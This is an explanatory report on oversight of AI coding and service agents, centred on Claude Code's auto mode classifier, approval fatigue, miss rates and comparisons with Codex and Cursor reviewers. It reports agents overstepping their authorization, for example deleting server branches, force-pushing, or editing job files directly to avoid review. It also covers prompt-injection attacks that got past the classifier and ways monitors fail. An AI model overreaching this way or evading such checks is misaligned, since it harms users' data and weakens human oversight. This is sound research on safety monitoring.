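Better models also weaken the argument that errors accumulate. Opus alone solved 96 per cent of the tasks in the third set, with about 17 calls per conversation. If any wrong call made the whole task fail, each call would have to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time. It is more likely that Opus makes some mistakes and corrects them. With Opus playing the customer, even Qwen solved all 114 tasks in the second set when it had a checklist and could reason before answering. For a company using models like these, the main reasons to script a support procedure are cost, speed and the need to prove that a step happened.

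The other tests by Vatsa and Eiers favour model-chosen steps more than the telecom ones do, though none shows a clear win:

- On one benchmark of retail customer service, the agent alone solved 66 of 80 attempts. Two versions of the controller also solved 66, and a third solved 61. A second retail benchmark showed no significant difference either.
- On the handling of failed software tests at Mozilla, Qwen chose its own steps at an average cost of $13.23 per failure, when it had the same prices and probabilities as the controller. The controller cost $14.16. The comparison covers only 169 failures, and a simple fixed rule cost the same as Qwen.
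- On repairing faults in SymPy, a mathematics library, the best controller solved 19 of 63 attempts and the agent alone solved 14, which is not a significant difference. A simple rule that stopped the agent at its first passing test also solved 19.

The SymPy result arises because most of a coding agent's work is writing the repair, which no table of states can do in advance. Vatsa and Eiers measured this by replaying their controllers over conversations the models had handled alone. The state determined what to send on 98 per cent of Opus's turns in telecom, but on only 15 to 22 per cent of the coding agent's turns. A company could run the same test on its own records before deciding whether to build a controller.

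Vatsa and Eiers also cite a 2026 study by Zhang, Kweon and Han, which found that enforcing a recorded task state helps when failures are frequent and the state is enough to determine the decision. Enforcement does harm when it is wrong. A model that chooses its own steps can ignore a bad suggestion, but it cannot bypass a bad rule in code.

### What people build in practice

Many people build agents without a team of engineers. One popular tool is n8n, an automation platform where users connect apps and language models by drawing a diagram. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a language model. It traced whether the model's output could reach an outside service, such as email or a database, and which steps came between the two.

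| Path from the model's output | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches an outside service through code, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Reaches an outside service with nothing detected in between | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Reaches no outside service | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Needs a person's approval first | 167 | 2.8% |
| Could not be traced | 372 | 6.2% |

About 4 per cent of the workflows whose output reaches an outside service include human approval. The software may have missed some approval steps, because it counted only those that were clearly labelled. A workflow without an approval step can also leave the final decision to a person. One template in the study, for example, sorts incoming email and saves its replies as drafts, so a person decides whether to send them.

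Fallbacks are more common but usually basic. Tang and colleagues found error-handling settings in 1,829 workflows (30 per cent), but could link them to the model's output in only 684. Most of these settings make a step retry or continue despite the error, and dedicated error-handling routes were rare. A retry helps if the model returns garbled data, but none of these settings would detect a well-formed reply that is wrong, or a survey that the model never sent.

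The diagrams show how people designed these workflows, but Tang and colleagues didn't observe them running. Public templates are often demonstrations, so companies may add approvals and error handling before relying on them.

One template in the study has a fuller design. A model drafts content, and the workflow sends it to a person through Slack or email. The workflow publishes the draft if the person approves it, follows a separate path if they reject it, and passes the request to a manager if nobody answers in time. Waymo's cars had no such alternative when their requests went unanswered during the blackout.

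## A coding agent whose permission prompts gave way to a classifier

At the start of 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked the user for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. During the year Anthropic moved most of those decisions from the user to a second model, an arrangement it calls *auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March as a research preview for team customers. It became the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*.

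### Prompts that people stopped reading

A permission prompt stops the agent from running a command until the user approves it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the acceptance rate had reached 97 per cent by August.

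Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Some rules allowed every command. Many more allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

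*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had blanket approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because prompts show a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, for example, approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented before starting work. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the contrast is at best weak evidence that they approve single commands without reading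 them.

Software practitioners' own accounts are more direct evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

### How often the agent asks and users interrupt

Before auto mode existed, experienced users were already letting Claude Code act without case-by-case approval more often than new users were. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of them. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

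Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but people who disliked the tool probably left long before their 750th session, so the difference may partly reflect who kept using it.

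Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, a steeper increase than for interruptions. Anthropic had a model sort the reasons in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table gives the five most common reasons for each kind of stop.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
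|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain technical background | 32% |
| To collect test results or other data about a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
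| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons people interrupt Claude, though some corrections may have prevented harm. The interruption rate is therefore a better measure of how closely people steer the work than of how well they guard against accidents. Anthropic adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

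### One command through the layers

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's history, and some branches are on the developer's own computer while others are on a shared server. Claude lists the branches, picks the ones that look old and proposes a command to delete several from the server. Anthropic's internal incident log contains a case like this. In auto mode, the command goes through these steps:

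1. Claude Code compares the command with rules that the user or an administrator has written. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule normally lets it run. No rule matches this one.
2. Claude can read files, and edit most files in the project folder, without review. Deleting branches from a server is neither.
3. A second model, the *classifier*, looks at the developer's request and the proposed command and gives a bare yes or no. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking, and it flags the deletion.
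4. The classifier looks at the same material again, and this time reasons before it decides. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the local branches. It blocks the command.
5. Claude receives the refusal and a reason, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. It might delete only local branches, or ask the developer which ones to remove.

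Most commands that reach the classifier pass at the third step, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that the fast check flags.

| Layer | Who or what decides | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rules | A person, in advance | Boundary |
| Ask rules | A person, in advance | Transition rule, from acting to asking |
| Free edits in the project folder | Anthropic's engineers, in code | Boundary around the agent's own learned policy |
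| Fast and slow checks | A trained model applying written criteria | Learned policy, used as a runtime monitor |
| Refusal with a reason | Code delivers it, and Claude chooses the next step | Fallback, carried out by a learned policy |

Like a shield in reinforcement learning, the classifier filters one action at a time, but its decisions aren't backed by a proof. Its criteria look like written rules, but a trained model has to interpret them, just as a model interprets the 30-day return rule in a model-directed customer-service agent. In March the criteria included more than 20 descriptions of actions to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or sending internal data outside the company.

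The difference matters when users set their own limits. If a developer types "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to the server. But it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at every check, and the message can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who wants "a hard guarantee". Deny rules can also fail, because they match the text of a command, and in one optional setting Claude can run commands in forms that the rules don't match.

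Auto mode also suspends some of the user's rules. An allow rule that covers every Python command would let Claude run almost anything without a check, so Claude Code ignores such rules until the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, still apply.

Anthropic limits what the classifier can see. Claude Code removes Claude's explanations, so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and tool output, so that hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. This also removes evidence the classifier could use. If the user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found that ID in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since restored a few facts. For instance, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and shows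 the classifier the result.

### Three refusals in a row

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. This is a written transition rule, since ordinary code counts the blocks and users can't change either threshold.

The rule is useful because Claude responds to a refusal by looking for another way to do the task, and each new command gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the classifier misses 17 per cent of dangerous commands and its errors are independent. If Claude tried three equally dangerous commands, the chance that at least one would get through would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 per cent. In practice the alternative is usually safer than the original, but the limit on consecutive refusals is low because the risk grows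 with each attempt.

False alarms should rarely trigger the rule by chance. If the classifier blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless calls, it would take about 5,000 such calls to produce 20 blocks. In practice, though, errors tend to cluster. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the systems of the company using the agent, in which case it may block the same harmless step repeatedly.

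Like Cruise's stopping rule, the counter depends on its input. It counts the classifier's refusals, so a dangerous command that the classifier allows does not raise the count.

An unattended run may have no user to prompt. Claude Code originally ended the run at this point. According to the current documentation, it now blocks the action and lets Claude keep working. This suits a long overnight job, but it also means that an agent can keep trying after the third refusal, or the twentieth, without anyone checking what it is trying to do.

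### Anthropic's March figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before it released auto mode. The first contained 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second contained 52 real cases in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the employee had authorised. The third contained 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
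|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes nearly all the unnecessary interventions, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the fast check had caught. A user who got a false alarm on one call in 12 would probably switch auto mode off, much as F-16 pilots would have switched off a collision-avoidance system that pulled up for no reason.

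Seventeen per cent of 52 is only about nine actions, so the true miss rate for cases like these could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

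### The study of 1,053 testers

For the August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

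The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tired human reviewer to the classifier would have helped very little. People caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

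This is good evidence that people's attention fades when they approve commands all day, as it does for drivers who supervise a reliable car. It is weaker evidence about what developers would catch in their own projects, because the testers had no production database at risk and were paid to complete the task. The dangerous commands were also "clearly dangerous", which may have helped the classifier more than people who were barely reading. Real overreach is less obvious, and the classifier had missed 17 per cent of it.

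People did much better in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond its assigned tasks.

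- People who approved every action separately blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach.
- When a model reviewed the actions first and passed doubtful ones to the person, the figure was 53.9 per cent. The model had flagged all seven actions, so every failure was an approval by a person.
- People who wrote standing rules in advance blocked about 40 per cent. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up.

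Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of technical ones. The gap between 13.6 and 59.6 per cent therefore reflects the number and wording of prompts more than people's general ability to supervise software. It also suggests that fewer, clearer prompts would recover some of the protection lost to approval fatigue.

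Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June. Among those that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The sessions involved real projects, an advantage over the testers' artificial task. But users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect which work they gave to each, as with Tesla's crash rates. A model also graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share data.

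### Requests that leave out the limits

Outside researchers got much worse results with deliberately vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or delete old files and branches. The researchers decided exactly which items each request allowed Claude to touch, and included similar items that were off limits. Claude attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81 per cent.

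Nearly half of those misses never reached the classifier. When the expected command wasn't available, Claude sometimes opened the file that listed the jobs or stored objects and edited it directly. The file was in the project folder, so the edit needed no review. Anthropic exempted such edits because developers can inspect and undo changes to source code using the project's version history. That reasoning is sensible for source code, but it doesn't hold for a file that controls something outside the folder.

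The classifier still missed 70 per cent of the unsafe actions that it did review, and it blocked 32 per cent of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates don't contradict the 17 per cent figure from March, because their test focuses on the hardest cases, while Anthropic's focuses on overreach that arose in ordinary work.

A later experiment explains much of the failure. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and two other agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93 per cent and Qwen Code's 80 per cent. But 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had read. For example, the user had asked the agent to delete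 old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating whose items the agent could change, in which environment and for which part of the software. They replayed the recorded actions:

| | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the limit stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the limit stated |
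|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's starting figure is higher here than 54 per cent because the same checker made different decisions when given the same 24 actions again. The improvement is still large. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, which set a clear limit, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the checkers had none to catch.

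The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a busy developer's won't always be. A more practical approach is for the agent to ask when a request is vague, but auto mode encourages Claude to keep going without stopping to ask. In the usage study, 13 per cent of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague request, and these tests suggest that such questions prevent more harm than a prompt before every command.

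### Automated reviewers at OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex applies a written boundary first. It runs in a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment where the operating system restricts which files a program can change and whether it can reach the network. A model reviews only requests to do something outside the sandbox. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, this changes who answers a request but not what the sandbox permits.

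*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions. The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of invented cases of overreach.

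Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a small model that can open and search the project's files before deciding whether to block an action. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the model blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 per cent of conversations are interrupted at least once, but doesn't give a miss rate.

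| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without model review | Reading, most edits in the project, commands the user has allowed | Anything the sandbox permits | Commands on an allowed list or in a sandbox |
| What the reviewer can consult | Requests and commands, plus selected facts | Requests, commands and tool outputs, with read-only checks | Project files as well as the request |
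| After repeated refusals | Prompts the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Some blocks lead to a question for the user |

Giving the reviewer more information doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Codex's reviewer could read tool outputs, yet it missed the largest share of out-of-scope actions. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually explaining that the action was small or reversible. A written rule that blocked every poorly authorised action would have stopped all 16, however the model rated the risk.

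### Attacks and isolation

In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison objected to auto mode on the day of its release. His main concern is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. A protection that relies on AI can give different answers to the same question, and an attacker needs only one wrong answer. Willison wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that limits access to files and network connections deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same result.

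In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve commands, but pointed out that it would have let through 11 per cent of the testers' dangerous commands. That miss rate is a bigger problem for attacks than for accidents. An agent rarely makes a dangerous mistake, so a check that stops most of them removes most of the harm, but an attacker can keep trying until something works.

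Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newer models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against an OpenAI model with Codex's Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the comparison. The test shows little about the classifier, because only 0.09 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models even without auto mode. In a separate exercise with invented attacks, the safety organisation Apollo Research helped Anthropic reduce the classifier's miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent.

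Less than two weeks after the default changed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got past auto mode. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports three successes in five runs for the main version, and three and four in five for two set-ups of a variant. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, since three successes are compatible with anything from about 15 to 95 per cent, but they do show that the zero result in the commissioned test doesn't extend to attacks of a different kind. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, adds that in a few runs Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop it, but the classifier unnecessarily blocked the command that would have done so.

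A sandbox would limit the damage whether or not a model recognised the attack, and it can also reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84 per cent fewer prompts when Claude Code automatically approves sandboxed commands, but warns that the protection depends on correct configuration. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and tasks that need the network break the isolation.

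Isolation also can't prevent unwise actions within the access an agent has been given. A developer who wants Claude to manage branches on a shared server has to give it access to that server, and the sandbox will then let it delete the wrong branches. The classifier is useful for catching such mistakes, so there is a good case for using both. Claude Code lets users combine them, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the same combination for the company's own staff, with a compulsory sandbox, restricted network access and automated review.

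Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A team can enforce this with an ask rule for the few commands that affect those systems, because ask rules prompt the user even in auto mode. Users are more likely to read these prompts when they see only a few a day.
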